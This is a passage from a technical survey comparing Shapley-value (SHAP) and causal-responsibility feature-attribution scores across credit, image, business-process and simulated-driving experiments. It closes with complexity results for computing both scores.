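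They set aside coalitions of middling size because each has a tiny weight. This is a mistake, because there are so many of these coalitions that every coalition size has the same total weight, $1/n$. A better reason is that once a coalition's values match only applicants with the same prediction, adding more features can't change the expected output. Their algorithm uses this fact to save time. This reason doesn't cover coalitions of just a few features, which may still match applicants with different predictions.

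Bertossi and colleagues conjecture that the low score is an artifact of the empirical distribution, but their appendix gives some reason to doubt this. They also ran KernelSHAP, Lundberg and Lee's approximation, which normally uses marginal expectations and so isn't limited to combinations in the data. KernelSHAP also seldom ranked the latest inquiry first, so the disagreement with RESP may come partly from the scores themselves.

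KernelSHAP took 0.78 seconds per applicant, compared with 19.8 for the exact SHAP calculation. But its top four features had a Jaccard coefficient of only 0.44 with those of exact SHAP. Bertossi and colleagues attribute the difference to approximation error. It could also arise because the two calculations treat missing features differently, which gives them different target values when features are correlated.

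### Card-fraud predictions and the number of buckets

The second dataset contains 284,807 credit-card transactions, of which 492 were fraudulent. It has 30 numerical features, 28 of them anonymised. Bertossi and colleagues trained a logistic regression on a balanced sample and explained the 846 test transactions it labelled as fraud. Most of these must have been false alarms, since a random tenth of the data would contain only about 49 frauds.

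Features with very precise values are a problem for both scores. Computing RESP requires trying too many values, and fixing one feature to compute SHAP leaves only one matching transaction. Bertossi and colleagues therefore divided each feature's values into buckets with equal numbers of transactions and replaced each value with its bucket's average. As the number of buckets grew, one score's running time rose and the other's fell.

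| Buckets per feature | RESP | SHAP |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | Under 4 minutes | Not reported |
| 100 | Not reported | Stopped after 24 hours |
| 500 | About 11 hours | Over 16 hours |
| 8,000 | Not reported | 17 minutes |

As the number of buckets increases, RESP slows down because contingencies with one change require trying pairs of values. SHAP speeds up because each bucket contains fewer transactions, so its search through coalitions ends sooner. RESP's most common top features stayed much the same from 10 to 500 buckets, while SHAP's top features became more evenly spread as the buckets got smaller and there was less data to average over.

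Bertossi and colleagues conclude that RESP is robust to the choice of buckets and that SHAP is not. But the instability they describe comes from conditioning on the empirical distribution. They could have tested SHAP on the product distribution for this model by explaining the log-odds of fraud, which logistic regression models as a linear function of its inputs. They could then have used the simple SHAP formula for linear models, which needs no buckets and takes almost no time to compute. This explains a number instead of the yes-or-no label, but it would have separated the effect of the attribution score from that of the distribution.

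With 500 buckets, the two top-four lists shared one or two features for 84% of the transactions and none for 10.5%. The paper's main text instead reports an overlap of at least two features for 85%. That can't be right, because the average Jaccard coefficient would then be at least 0.28, and the reported average is 0.22.

RESP and SHAP agreed more on the top features than on the full lists. RESP's first choice was in SHAP's top four for 75.4% of transactions, and SHAP's first choice was in RESP's top four for 67.4%. Random rankings would give about 13%. Because the features are anonymised, readers cannot judge which answer is more plausible where the methods disagree.

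### Later tests on credit data

Later surveys add no new comparison of RESP and SHAP. *The Shapley Value in Database Management* (Bertossi, Livshits and colleagues, 2024) still cites only the 2020 experiments. But other researchers have tested SHAP against related scores.

The closest test uses a score much like COUNTER. Cheon, Friedler and Ustun (2024), in *Feature Responsiveness Scores*, measure the share of possible changes to one feature that would get a refused applicant the loan. They leave out the applicant's current value and any change she can't make, such as becoming younger. They also count side effects on other features, so a longer account history makes her older. In their example, an applicant has three loans and no guarantor. Having two loans or none would get her approved but having one would not, so the number of loans scores 2/3. A guarantor scores 1 and age scores 0.

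They applied the score to FICO's data and two other credit datasets, and checked whether changing just one of SHAP's top four features could reverse a refusal. The table gives the results for logistic regression as percentages of refused applicants. The last column is for SHAP lists restricted to features that people can change.

| Dataset | Such a feature exists | SHAP's top four include one | Restricted top four include one |
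|---|---|---|---|
| FICO | 41.0% | 22.7% | 29.7% |
| German credit | 74.2% | 0.0% | 34.9% |
| Give Me Some Credit | 72.4% | 53.2% | 66.9% |

On the FICO data, 77.3% of SHAP's lists had no feature that would help the applicant if changed alone, but for most of those applicants no such feature existed. Among applicants who did have one, SHAP's list included it for about 55%, and the restricted list for about 72%. The result on the German data was much worse. This is good evidence that an applicant who wants to know which single change would help shouldn't rely on SHAP's top features.

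Cheon and colleagues judge SHAP by their own score, whose lists pass the test by definition, so the result isn't evidence that SHAP misdescribes the model. RESP wouldn't be guaranteed to pass, because a feature that needs a second change to alter the prediction can outrank one that doesn't.

Like the indices for the refused loan, COUNTER and the responsiveness score don't show which way a feature must change. One applicant with a monthly income of 4,100 dollars could get a loan by changing income alone, but only by earning at least 581 dollars less. A letter that named income as the main reason for the refusal would mislead this person into trying to earn more.

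In *Towards Unifying Feature Attribution and Counterfactual Explanations*, Mothilal and Tan (2020) used ideas from actual causality to test SHAP and LIME. They used a program to search for up to eight different inputs that would reverse a prediction by changing only one highly ranked feature. On the German credit data, the success rate for each of the top three features was below 50%, and often below 30%. Changing only the features outside the top three succeeded almost every time.

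That comparison is uneven because it sets one feature against 17, and because a feature with few possible values can't supply eight different inputs. A fairer finding is that higher-ranked features generally had higher success rates, so the rankings carried some information about what could reverse a prediction. Mothilal and Tan also scored features by how often the program changed them when it could change any feature. On the German data, which has 20 features, one version of this score had a correlation below 0.25 with both SHAP and LIME. The score agreed better with SHAP and LIME on the two datasets with eight features.

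### Responsibility as fault diagnosis

Bertossi's 2026 paper links responsibility to fault diagnosis by drawing on an older field, consistency-based diagnosis. Its first example is a circuit where an AND gate feeds an OR gate. The OR gate's other input is 1, so the circuit should output 1, but it outputs 0. A fault in the OR gate would explain this, but a fault in the AND gate alone would not, so the OR gate has responsibility 1 and the AND gate has responsibility 0.

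Bertossi explains a classifier in the same way, treating the feature values as the components and supposing that the output should have been the opposite. A diagnosis is then a set of features whose reversal produces that opposite output. His example simplifies to $x_1\wedge(x_2\vee(x_3\wedge x_4))$ at (1,0,1,0), where the output is 0. Reversing either $x_2$ or $x_4$ alone changes the output to 1, so each has responsibility 1. $x_1$ and $x_3$ belong to no minimal diagnosis and have responsibility 0.

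The translation lets researchers use existing diagnosis algorithms. These first look for conflicts, which are sets of components that can't all be working normally given what happened. For a classifier, a conflict is a sufficient set, meaning a set of feature values that rules out the opposite output. The minimal diagnoses are the minimal sets that overlap with every conflict, just as the minimal change sets are the minimal sets that overlap with every sufficient set. Responsibility can also be used to rank components in diagnosis, because those in the smallest diagnoses score highest.

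The paper has no experiments, so it does not test RESP against SHAP. It covers only binary features and leaves features with more values for further work. That extension is necessary for credit data, because a diagnosis identifies which features to change but not which new values would work or how common those values are. Johan de Kleer and colleagues had already suggested using probabilities to select the most relevant diagnoses, and Bertossi proposes combining that idea with responsibility.

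## Image classifiers explained by responsibility maps

Changing one of the tens of thousands of pixels in a photograph hardly ever changes its label, whereas changing one of the few dozen features in a credit application is often enough to reverse the decision. The program ReX therefore scores whole regions of an image and then subdivides the important ones. *Causal Explanations for Image Classifiers* (Chockler, Kelly and colleagues, 2026) describes ReX and compares it with eight other tools, two of which estimate Shapley values.

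ReX developed from two earlier programs listed on its *Background information* page. DeepCover (2020) adapted a statistical technique for locating software faults. DC-Causal (2021) introduced causal reasoning and handled partly hidden objects. ReX still extracts its explanations from a ranking of pixels, as DeepCover did.

### Sufficient responsibility

The causal model has two layers, as for other classifiers, but its input variables only record which pixels are visible. A pixel's variable is 1 if it has its original value and 0 if it is masked, or replaced by a fixed value such as black. The output variable is 1 if the classifier still gives the original label. An explanation is a set of pixels that preserves the label when all other pixels are masked, provided no smaller part of the set also does so.

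This requirement is weaker than the one for minimal sufficient sets in Boolean classifiers, because a ReX explanation only has to work when the other pixels are masked. Chockler and colleagues considered the stronger requirement but found that it gives less intuitive results for images.

The model also assumes that pixels don't affect each other. Chockler and Halpern, in *Explaining Image Classifiers*, make the same assumption but concede that it is generally false, because if a group of pixels shows a cat's ear, there should be an eye below it. The ReX paper replies that this is only a correlation. Covering the ear leaves the eye's pixels unchanged, and the pixels are the classifier's only input. The reply is sound when the question is about the classifier, for the same reason that a program's inputs can be independent even when a loan applicant's attributes are not.

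The sufficient responsibility of a pixel $p$ is

$$\frac{1}{\min\{|S| : S\text{ is an explanation that contains }p\}},$$

or 0 if no explanation contains it. The formula has the same shape as the degree of responsibility, but the sets in it are different. Chockler and Halpern's original measure starts from the photograph as it is and counts how many changes it takes to lose the label. Sufficient responsibility starts from a fully masked image and counts how many pixels have to be restored to bring the label back.

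Chockler and colleagues prove that their measure is the usual degree of responsibility for a different event, in which every pixel is masked and the classifier no longer assigns the photograph's label. This assumes that the classifier labels a blank image differently from the photograph.

### One round on four regions

ReX begins by cutting the image into four rectangles at random positions. There are 15 ways to leave at least one rectangle visible, and the classifier has already labelled the complete image, so ReX tests the other 14.

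Suppose the photograph shows a bus and the classifier labels it "bus" whenever the bottom right region is visible or the top left and bottom left regions are both visible. Nine of the 14 partly masked images keep the label "bus". The five that lose it show only the top left, top right or bottom left region, or the top right with one of the two left regions. The explanations at this level are {bottom right} and {top left, bottom left}.

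| Region | Sufficient responsibility | Responsibility for the label | Shapley value against the masked image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bottom right | 1 | 1/2 | 2/3 |
| Top left | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/6 |
| Bottom left | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/6 |
| Top right | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The third column shows each region's responsibility for the label, as originally defined. Masking a single region never removes the label, because one of the two explanations always remains intact. Masking the bottom-right region and either left region does remove it, so all three regions get 1/2. Sufficient responsibility ranks the bottom-right region first because that region is enough on its own to keep the label. The Shapley value gives the same ranking as sufficient responsibility here, when a coalition is worth 1 if it keeps the label and 0 otherwise.

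The two kinds of responsibility differ more when there is only one explanation. In an example from the paper, the label requires both regions on the left. Each region has a sufficient responsibility of 1/2 but a responsibility of 1 for the label. The same difference occurs for AND when responsibility is computed from sufficient sets.

Chockler and colleagues' pseudocode for this step doesn't match their definition. It finds the smallest number $k$ of masked regions at which masking one more removes the label, and returns $1/(k+1)$, which is the original measure. For the image that needs both left regions, it would return 1 for each, but the text gives 0.5. The mistake may be only in the printed pseudocode, but anyone reimplementing ReX has to choose between two measures that can rank regions differently.

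### From four regions to a ranking of pixels

By default, ReX next takes the label-preserving combination with the smallest area, cuts each of its regions into four again, and repeats the test. If the four rectangles in the bus example are equal in size, it continues with the bottom right one and leaves the pair on the left unexplored. When a combination has two regions, ReX subdivides one while keeping the other at its original values, then swaps their roles. Masking the other region would remove the label no matter how ReX divided the first.

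The subdivision stops when a region has fewer than 10 pixels or when all four parts have the same responsibility. The second condition can be met at the start, for example when the object is in the middle of the image and each quadrant contains an essential piece of it. Only a different partition can then separate the object from its surroundings.

ReX therefore repeats the procedure, by default with 20 random starting partitions. For each partition, it divides a region's responsibility equally among the region's pixels and adds each pixel's share to that pixel's running total. For a photograph of a bus partly hidden by a person, the map was crude after one partition. With more partitions, it had a peak on each side of the person, and after 100 the strongest peak was around the rear tyre.

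The last stage restores pixels to a masked image one at a time, starting with the highest total, until the classifier gives the original label. For the bus, Chockler and colleagues extracted two explanations from a map made with 30 partitions. One was the rear tyre, and the other was mainly the front tyre with a very small piece of the rear one.

The final set is certain to be sufficient, because ReX has tested it on the classifier. It may not be minimal, because the extraction never removes pixels that later additions have made unnecessary. The ranking can also be misleading if important pixels are scattered among unimportant ones, since ReX may then discard the regions that contain them. Chockler and colleagues accept that this can happen, particularly with images designed to fool a classifier, but say they don't encounter it in practice.

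The approximation also changes what the numbers mean. If the smallest explanation containing a pixel has 1,500 pixels, the pixel's sufficient responsibility is 1/1,500. ReX's totals depend instead on the size of the final regions. A region of 10 pixels with responsibility 1/2 adds 0.05 to each pixel's total, while a region of 10,000 pixels with responsibility 1 adds 0.0001. The map is useful for ranking pixels, but it doesn't show how many pixels the label needs.

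The number of calls ReX makes to the classifier grows in proportion to the number of pixels, while checking every set of pixels would take exponentially many calls. ReX needs only the classifier's output labels, so it works on a proprietary model whose internal layers are inaccessible.

### ReX against two SHAP variants and six other tools

Chockler and colleagues tested ReX on three standard image classifiers: ResNet50, the vision transformer ViT-B/32 and ConvNeXt-Large. They used images from ImageNet, Pascal VOC2012 and ECSSD. They also used their own set, Photobombing, which they made by covering parts of ImageNet images without changing the label.

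Of the eight other tools, KernelSHAP, LIME and RISE need only the classifier's outputs. RISE scores pixels by averaging the outputs over many random maskings. Integrated Gradients (IG) adds up the output's sensitivity to each pixel as the image gradually replaces a blank one. GradientSHAP uses a similar calculation to approximate Shapley values, and NoiseTunnel runs another tool, usually IG, on noisy copies of the image. Grad-CAM and LRP use the network's internal layers, and LRP ran only on ResNet50.

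The main measure is the size of the explanation. Since the other tools only rank pixels, Chockler and colleagues applied ReX's extraction stage to every ranking. They also calculated two scores for each ranking. The insertion score is the average confidence in the label as pixels are restored to a masked image in ranked order, and the deletion score is the average confidence as pixels are removed in that order. A good ranking should have a high insertion score and a low deletion score. Both scores are divided by the confidence for the full image, so they can exceed 1 if some pixels count against the label.

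The table gives the results on ImageNet for the tools that ran on all three models. Sizes are average percentages of the image.

| Tool | Size, ResNet50 | Size, ViT | Size, ConvNeXt | Insertion, ResNet50 | Deletion, ResNet50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReX | 3.3 | 16.9 | 2.9 | 1.11 | 0.34 |
| Grad-CAM | 4.9 | 62.8 | 3.4 | 1.01 | 0.41 |
| LIME | 6.5 | 22.5 | 4.9 | 0.99 | 0.33 |
| RISE | 10.3 | 33.6 | 6.2 | 0.89 | 0.37 |
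| NoiseTunnel | 18.5 | 39.0 | 11.2 | 0.76 | 0.13 |
| GradientSHAP | 28.6 | 38.7 | 13.9 | 0.65 | 0.10 |
| IG | 40.6 | 47.1 | 34.1 | 0.53 | 0.18 |
| KernelSHAP | 66.9 | 54.8 | 43.6 | 0.25 | 0.26 |

ReX produced the smallest explanations in all twelve combinations of model and dataset. It had the highest insertion score in seven of them, including all four with ResNet50, and LIME had the highest in the other five.

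Size and insertion both favour a method designed to find small sufficient sets. The size test measures how soon a ranking produces such a set, using the definition that ReX approximates and the extraction stage that ReX already includes. The insertion score measures nearly the same thing without a cut-off. These results are good evidence that ReX finds small sufficient sets well, but Shapley values serve a different purpose, which is to divide the change in output among all the pixels.

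The deletion score is closer to Chockler and Halpern's original question of what has to change for the outcome to be different. GradientSHAP, a Shapley method, did best on this measure, with the lowest score in eleven of the twelve combinations. NoiseTunnel had the lowest score in the other.

Chockler and colleagues argue that a high deletion score doesn't indicate a bad explanation. In their example, a photograph of a starfish has four separate explanations, and ReX's map has a peak for each. The label persists until all four have been removed, so the deletion score is 0.32 even though the insertion score is 0.97. For a photograph of a bison with one point of interest, the deletion score is 0.1.

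The argument explains why scores differ between images, but less well why GradientSHAP scores lower than ReX on the same images. The paper suggests that a tool gets a low score by deleting pixels almost at random after it has removed the first explanation, which breaks up the remaining explanations. This is plausible because removing scattered pixels can damage a picture everywhere at once. The paper doesn't test this suggestion separately, but if it is right, the deletion score is a poor test of which pixels matter.

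Two further measures compare explanations with the position of objects. On Photobombing, between 95.5% and 97.5% of ReX's explanation lay outside the covering patch, compared with at most 92% for any other tool. On VOC2012 with ResNet50, 64% of ReX's explanation lay inside the outline people had drawn around the object, about twice the share for the next tool. On ECSSD, however, LIME or Grad-CAM scored higher than ReX with every model. These shares also depend on the explanation's size, because one that covers two-thirds of the image can't fit inside a small object.

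### Whether KernelSHAP had a fair test

KernelSHAP's results are so poor that they probably reflect how it was run. A random ranking of pixels should have equal insertion and deletion scores on average, because the visible pixels in both tests are then a random selection. KernelSHAP's two scores differ by at most 0.01 in all twelve combinations. On VOC2012, the share of its explanation inside the object was 16.4%, 16.9% and 16.8% for three very different models, as if it depended only on how much of the image the object fills.

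Chockler and colleagues conclude that KernelSHAP may not be a natural fit for explaining images. But KernelSHAP fits a simple model to masked images, as LIME does, and LIME was among the best tools. All the tools ran with default settings, and a default number of samples may be far too small to estimate a separate value for every pixel, whereas LIME normally groups pixels into segments first. The experiment therefore provides almost no evidence about accurately computed Shapley values. A fairer comparison would compute Shapley averages over ReX's own regions and refine them in the same way, so that only the score differed.

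Running times were similar for most tools. Grad-CAM produced its map almost instantly, the gradient-based tools took about 3 seconds, ReX and LIME about 4, and RISE about 10. Including the extraction stage, ReX took about 6 seconds and Grad-CAM about 4. Extraction adds less time for ReX because ReX reaches a sufficient set after fewer pixels.

### The value that replaces a masked pixel

An explanation depends on what the mask looks like, because it has to preserve the label on a masked image. A black region, for example, may resemble part of an object. *Activation-Deactivation* (Chanchal, Kelly and Chockler, 2025) illustrates the problem with photographs of an ibex and a platypus. With each of several masking values, the pixels extracted from the ibex photograph included no part of the animal, but the classifier still labelled them "ibex", and the same happened with the platypus.

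SHAP has the same difficulty because its masking value is a single reference input. Choosing a masking value is especially awkward for images, since nearly every partly masked photograph is unlike anything in the classifier's training data.

Chanchal and colleagues' remedy for convolutional networks, called ConvAD, leaves the pixels alone and switches off the parts of the network that respond to them. Each value inside a convolutional layer depends on a small window of the previous layer. ConvAD proceeds through the layers as follows:

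1. Run the layer on its input.
2. For each value the layer produces, calculate the share of its window that is visible.
3. If the share is above a threshold $\tau$, mark the position as visible, and otherwise mark it as masked.
4. Set the values at masked positions to zero before they can influence later layers, and use the new mask for the next layer.

If nothing is masked, the modified network gives exactly the same output as the original. An earlier method, LayerMask, doesn't guarantee this. ConvAD requires no further training, but it involves modifying the network's internals, so ReX can no longer treat the classifier as a black box.

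For the evaluation, Chanchal and colleagues used three convolutional networks and 150 images from each of three datasets. They obtained sufficient sets from ReX, LIME and Grad-CAM, first with four ordinary masking values and then with ConvAD and LayerMask. To measure robustness, they pasted each set onto 100 plain backgrounds of different colours and counted how often the label stayed the same. They report that ConvAD's average robustness was 30–40% higher than that of the other methods, and that its sets were up to 22% more likely to be sufficient for a different network. No ordinary masking value was consistently best.

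ConvAD also selected different pixels. The Dice score measures the overlap of two sets and is 1 if they are identical. The score was between 0.56 and 0.78 for pairs of ordinary masking values, but at most 0.47 between ConvAD and any of these values. An explanation can therefore change considerably while the image and the classifier stay the same.

A harder test was to paste the sets onto photographs of other things. Only about 20% of ConvAD's sets were then sufficient to preserve the label, even when each had given more than 90% of the original confidence with everything else in the image blanked out.

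ConvAD reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. A window at the edge of a masked region contains both visible and hidden pixels. With the threshold of 0 used in the experiments, ConvAD keeps the value computed from that window, so some information from hidden pixels leaks through. Zero is still a chosen value, although it now replaces a quantity inside the network. The method doesn't yet work for transformers such as ViT, and the evaluation didn't include SHAP, which could use the same modified network to compute the value of a coalition of pixels.

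### Explaining "no tumour"

A brain-scan classifier may answer "tumour" or "no tumour", and a doctor may need to justify either answer. ReX's definition doesn't give a useful explanation for "no tumour". The classifier would probably give a blank scan the same label, in which case no pixels have to be restored and the only explanation is the empty set.

Chockler and Halpern's account of absence uses a definition of explanation with two probabilities. The first, $\beta$, measures sufficiency as the probability that a random image gets the label once the chosen pixels have the specified values. The second, $\alpha$, measures necessity as the probability that, among images with those values and that label, at least one of the chosen pixels belongs to an actual cause of the label. No smaller subset of the chosen pixels may reach the same levels of both.

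The necessity condition requires only that an explanation be part of a cause, because an image can contain several explanations. A cat may be recognisable from its ears and nose, from its tail and hind paws, or from its front paws and fur. Changing the ears and nose alone would not remove the label, but changing them along with some of the other features would. Chockler and Halpern object that a stricter condition proposed by Mothilal and colleagues would be met only by all of these features together.

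Rare events cause a further problem. Suppose one scan in 1,000 shows a tumour. If we set almost any single pixel to a value from a healthy scan, the label will still be "no tumour" for about 999 scans in 1,000, so $\beta$ is about 0.999. $\alpha$ is also high, because changing that pixel together with some others would usually produce the label "tumour". These values absurdly make one arbitrary pixel an excellent explanation.

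Chockler and Halpern propose two changes that leave the definition as it is. The first is to take the probabilities from patients whom doctors suspect of having a tumour, since tumours are much more common among them. The second is to require $\alpha$ and $\beta$ to be very close to 1. An explanation then has to include pixels from all the most likely tumour sites, with values that rule out a tumour there.

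Using suspected patients as the background population, instead of ordinary patients, would help SHAP for the same reason. With ordinary patients, the expected output is already 0.999 in favour of "no tumour", so only 0.001 is left to divide among the pixels as Shapley values. If 30% of suspected patients have a tumour, 0.3 is left.

Expert radiologists justify a negative finding differently, by pointing to the most suspicious area and explaining why it is harmless. The definition can give this kind of explanation if the user lowers $\beta$, or considers only images in which the unsuspicious areas are blank. If the minimum tumour size is known, another, simpler explanation is a net of pixels that could not be part of a tumour and are spaced too closely for one to fit between them. This works because tumours look light on the scans. A similar net couldn't explain why a photograph contains no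 cat, because cats vary too much in colour.

Explanations of a "no tumour" classification are harder to find than to define. ReX and similar tools begin by ranking pixels, but a tumour could appear anywhere in the brain, so no pixel matters more than another for this classification. Chockler and Halpern leave an algorithm for finding these explanations to future work. ReX's website lists a 2025 paper on negative tumour classifications whose algorithm uses ReX's explanations.

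### Events in a business process

Unlike pixels, the events in a business process can affect one another. To explain predictions about such processes, Yaacov and colleagues built AC4PM, a tool that compares the sequence of events with other sequences the process could produce. These come from past records and a neural network trained to simulate the process. For each sequence with a different prediction, the tool finds the earliest point after which every known continuation also has the changed prediction. The events that differ up to that point are a candidate cause. AC4PM discards a candidate if the sequences show that part of it is enough to change the prediction, and then scores each event by the size of the smallest remaining cause that contains it.

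This is a simplified version of the original kind of responsibility. AC4PM never freezes an event at its actual value, because the result might be a sequence that the process can't produce. Yaacov and colleagues acknowledge that some scores may therefore be too high. The printed algorithm also divides by one more than the size of the cause, so an event that can change the prediction by itself scores 1/2 instead of 1. This doesn't affect the ranking.

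They compared AC4PM with LIME and KernelSHAP on 22 datasets, including hospital records and records of traffic fines. For each dataset they trained two classifiers, a neural network and XGBoost, which combines many decision trees. They then explained 10 predictions, running each tool 10 times. As in the experiments on images, they measured how many of the top-ranked events were needed to form a sufficient set. Here, a set of events is sufficient if every recorded sequence with those events had the same prediction.

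KernelSHAP ran out of memory on 12 of the 22 datasets. The table covers the other ten. The stability index measures how similar a tool's explanations are over repeated runs.

| Result on ten datasets | Neural network | XGBoost |
|---|---|---|
| AC4PM had the smaller explanation | 6 | 3 |
| KernelSHAP had the smaller explanation | 4 | 7 |
| AC4PM was more stable | 5 | 1 |
| KernelSHAP was more stable | 5 | 8 |
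| AC4PM was faster | 10 | 10 |

The two tools tied for stability on one dataset with XGBoost. Yaacov and colleagues write that AC4PM's explanations are consistently smaller than those of LIME and SHAP, but their figures don't support this for SHAP. AC4PM's explanations averaged 18% of the sequence with the neural network and 16% with XGBoost, compared with 20% and 14% for KernelSHAP. Neither score was clearly better at finding small sufficient sets, and neither was designed to find them.

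AC4PM's clearest advantage is practical. It ran on every dataset, although the slowest explanations took about 11 minutes on average. Among the datasets KernelSHAP could handle, those with the most event types took AC4PM between 1 and 5 seconds and KernelSHAP between 23 and 217 seconds. Much of KernelSHAP's difficulty comes from the data encoding, which has a separate input for every possible event at every position. A Shapley calculation that treated each position as one player would have far fewer players. The same would be true if it treated the purpose of a loan as one player.

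### Crashes of a simulated car

A self-driving car adds another complication because its decisions determine which inputs it receives. In *Explaining Failures of Cyber-Physical Systems with Actual Causality*, Elimelech, Yaacov and colleagues (2026) study a simulated car that a neural network steers along a track with round obstacles. They explain a crash by finding a smallest set of obstacles that is enough to produce the same crash without the others.

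Applying ReX's definition directly would give wrong answers in two ways. First, the car may crash before it reaches some of the obstacles, so Elimelech and colleagues build explanations only from obstacles that the car's sensor has detected. Second, removing an obstacle may put the car on a different path, where it crashes into something else, so they count a crash as the same only if the car hits the same obstacle. They keep the shape of the track fixed.

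An exhaustive search simulates the drive with every subset of the observed obstacles. A faster search removes obstacles at random and records the minimal sets whose removal prevents the original crash. Each obstacle's responsibility is 1 divided by the size of the smallest such set that contains it. The search then adds obstacles in order of responsibility until the crash recurs. An optional last step looks for a smaller set within the result.

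Elimelech and colleagues tested the searches on 32 crashes, eight for each number of obstacles. The table gives median results when the faster search used 200 random removals.

| Obstacles on the track | Exhaustive: size | Exhaustive: simulations | Ranking only: size | Ranking only: simulations | Ranking and last step: size | Ranking and last step: simulations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 2 | 64 | 5 | 205 | 2 | 237 |
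| 9 | 2.5 | 192 | 6 | 206 | 2.5 | 342 |
| 12 | 3 | 1,024 | 7 | 207 | 3 | 335 |
| 15 | 3 | 1,152 | 7.5 | 207 | 3 | 399 |

With the last step, the faster search found a smallest explanation for every crash. It needed about a third as many simulations as the exhaustive search on the tracks with 12 or 15 obstacles, but more on the simpler tracks. But with only 100 random removals, it took 1,261 simulations for crashes with 15 obstacles, slightly more than the exhaustive search.

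Without the last step, the explanations were more than twice as large as necessary, and using 300 random removals hardly helped. One likely reason is that the ranking gives an obstacle high responsibility if removing it, alone or with a few others, prevents the crash, whereas the explanation has to contain enough obstacles to reproduce the crash.

Elimelech and colleagues compare their searches only with each other, not with SHAP. They could have computed exact Shapley values for the observed obstacles without further simulations, because the exhaustive search already simulates every subset of them. They leave explanations based on removals to future work, but suggest that these may suit failures better. A sufficient set helps an engineer reproduce a rare crash, but finding out which obstacles to remove to prevent it requires the minimal change sets.

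## The cost of computing each score, with database queries as the test case

An exhaustive search for the obstacles behind a simulated crash runs the simulation once for every subset of the obstacles, so each added obstacle doubles the number of runs. The number of subsets grows this way for both Shapley values and degrees of responsibility. A Shapley value averages over all the subsets, but a degree of responsibility depends on one smallest set, so a search can stop once it has found that set and ruled out all smaller ones.

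### Finding one set and counting over all sets

Complexity theory classifies problems by how quickly the work of solving them grows with the size of the input. A problem counts as tractable if an algorithm can solve it in polynomial time, meaning that the number of steps grows no faster than a fixed power of the input size.

A yes-or-no question belongs to the class NP if every "yes" has a short proof that a program can check in polynomial time. One example, under the original Halpern–Pearl definition, is whether some contingency of at most three changes makes a binary feature decisive. The contingency is the proof, and a program can check it by running the classifier twice. The hardest questions in NP are called NP-complete. Nobody has found a polynomial-time algorithm for any of them, and an algorithm for one would yield polynomial-time algorithms for all the others.

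The class #P contains the counting versions of NP problems, such as counting how many inputs make a Boolean formula output 1. Counting solutions is at least as hard as deciding whether one exists, because a count above zero shows that one does. Seinosuke Toda proved that a program that could get any such count in a single step could solve every problem in NP, and in the higher classes described below, in polynomial time.

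Computing an exact degree of responsibility takes more than one NP question. *What Causes a System to Satisfy a Specification?*, by Chockler, Halpern and Kupferman, gives the example of a circuit that outputs 1 if $X\wedge Y$, $X\wedge Z$, $Y\wedge Z$ or $X\wedge U$ holds. When all four inputs are 1, changing $X$ alone has no effect because $Y\wedge Z$ still holds. If $Y$ is changed to 0, the output is still 1, and changing $X$ then makes it 0, so $X$ has a responsibility of 1/2. The paper gives 1/3, based on a contingency with two changes. Finding a contingency with $k$ changes shows only that the score is at least $1/(k+1)$. The exact score also requires proof that no smaller contingency works.

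Binary search can find the size of the smallest contingency with few NP questions, because each answer halves the range of possible sizes. With 1,000 features, ten questions are enough. The class $\mathrm{FP}^{\mathrm{NP}[\log n]}$ contains the functions that a polynomial-time program can compute when the number of NP questions it asks grows with the logarithm of the input size. Chockler and colleagues proved that computing responsibility is complete for this class in binary models under the original definition, so it is among the hardest problems in the class.

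Causation is harder to decide under the updated definition because the outcome must hold under every part of the contingency. We must now decide whether a contingency exists such that all its parts pass a test, and problems of this form make up the class $\Sigma_2^P$. The table gives the results that Aleksandrowicz and colleagues prove or collect.

| Definition and model | Checking a proposed cause | Computing its responsibility |
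|---|---|---|
| Original, binary variables | NP-complete | $\mathrm{FP}^{\mathrm{NP}[\log n]}$-complete |
| Original, any variables | $\Sigma_2^P$-complete | $\mathrm{FP}^{\Sigma_2^P[\log n]}$-complete |
| Updated, one-variable causes | $\Sigma_2^P$-complete | $\mathrm{FP}^{\Sigma_2^P[\log n]}$-complete |
| Updated, causes of any size | $D_2^P$-complete | $\mathrm{FP}^{D_2^P[\log n]}$-complete |

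A $D_2^P$ question combines a $\Sigma_2^P$ question with one of the opposite form, "for all ... there exists". The second question checks minimality, which requires that no smaller part of a cause with several variables also passes. Restricting the updated definition to binary variables makes neither problem easier.

These results also apply to classifiers with independent features. In Aleksandrowicz and colleagues' hardness proof for one-variable causes, every variable copies its value from the context, and the outcome is a Boolean formula in those variables. This is a causal model of depth two, so even deciding whether a feature has non-zero responsibility is $\Sigma_2^P$-complete for a classifier given as a formula. The problem is in NP if changing features from their values in the instance can move the output in only one direction, because then if a contingency leaves the output unchanged,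 so does every subset of its changes.

### SHAP on formulas with two features per clause

In the paper that introduced RESP, Bertossi and colleagues prove that exact SHAP is #P-hard even for very simple formulas with independent features. The formulas are monotone 2CNF, an AND of clauses that are each an OR of two unnegated features, such as $(x_1\vee x_2)\wedge(x_2\vee x_3)$. Counting the inputs that satisfy such a formula is a standard #P-complete problem.

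The proof shows that anyone who could compute SHAP scores could also do this counting. Take the instance in which every feature is 1, and let each feature be 0 or 1 with equal probability in the background. The output for the instance is 1, and the expected output is the share $p$ of inputs that satisfy the formula. By efficiency,

$$\sum_{i=1}^n\phi_i=1-p,$$

so adding up the $n$ scores gives $p$, and multiplying $p$ by $2^n$ gives the count. In the example, the scores are 1/12, 5/24 and 1/12. They sum to 3/8, so $p=5/8$, and five of the eight inputs satisfy the formula.

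Responsibility is trivial to compute for the same formulas at the same instance. The output changes to 0 when both features of some clause are set to 0. The minimal change sets are therefore the clauses, so every feature that appears in the formula has responsibility 1/2.

At the instance where every feature is 0, changing the output to 1 requires changing at least one feature from every clause. If the features are points and the clauses are lines between them, such a set is a vertex cover, and finding a smallest one is NP-hard. In the example, the minimal change sets are {2} and {1,3}, so $x_2$ has responsibility 1 and the others have 1/2. The SHAP scores now sum to $-p$, so they are as hard to compute as before. How hard responsibility is to compute can therefore depend on which output is being explained, while SHAP with this background is hard for both.

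The proof doesn't work with a single reference input, because the scores then sum to the difference between two known outputs, which gives no information about the count. Even so, Shapley values aren't easy to compute in general, as the database results below show.

### Decision trees and circuits

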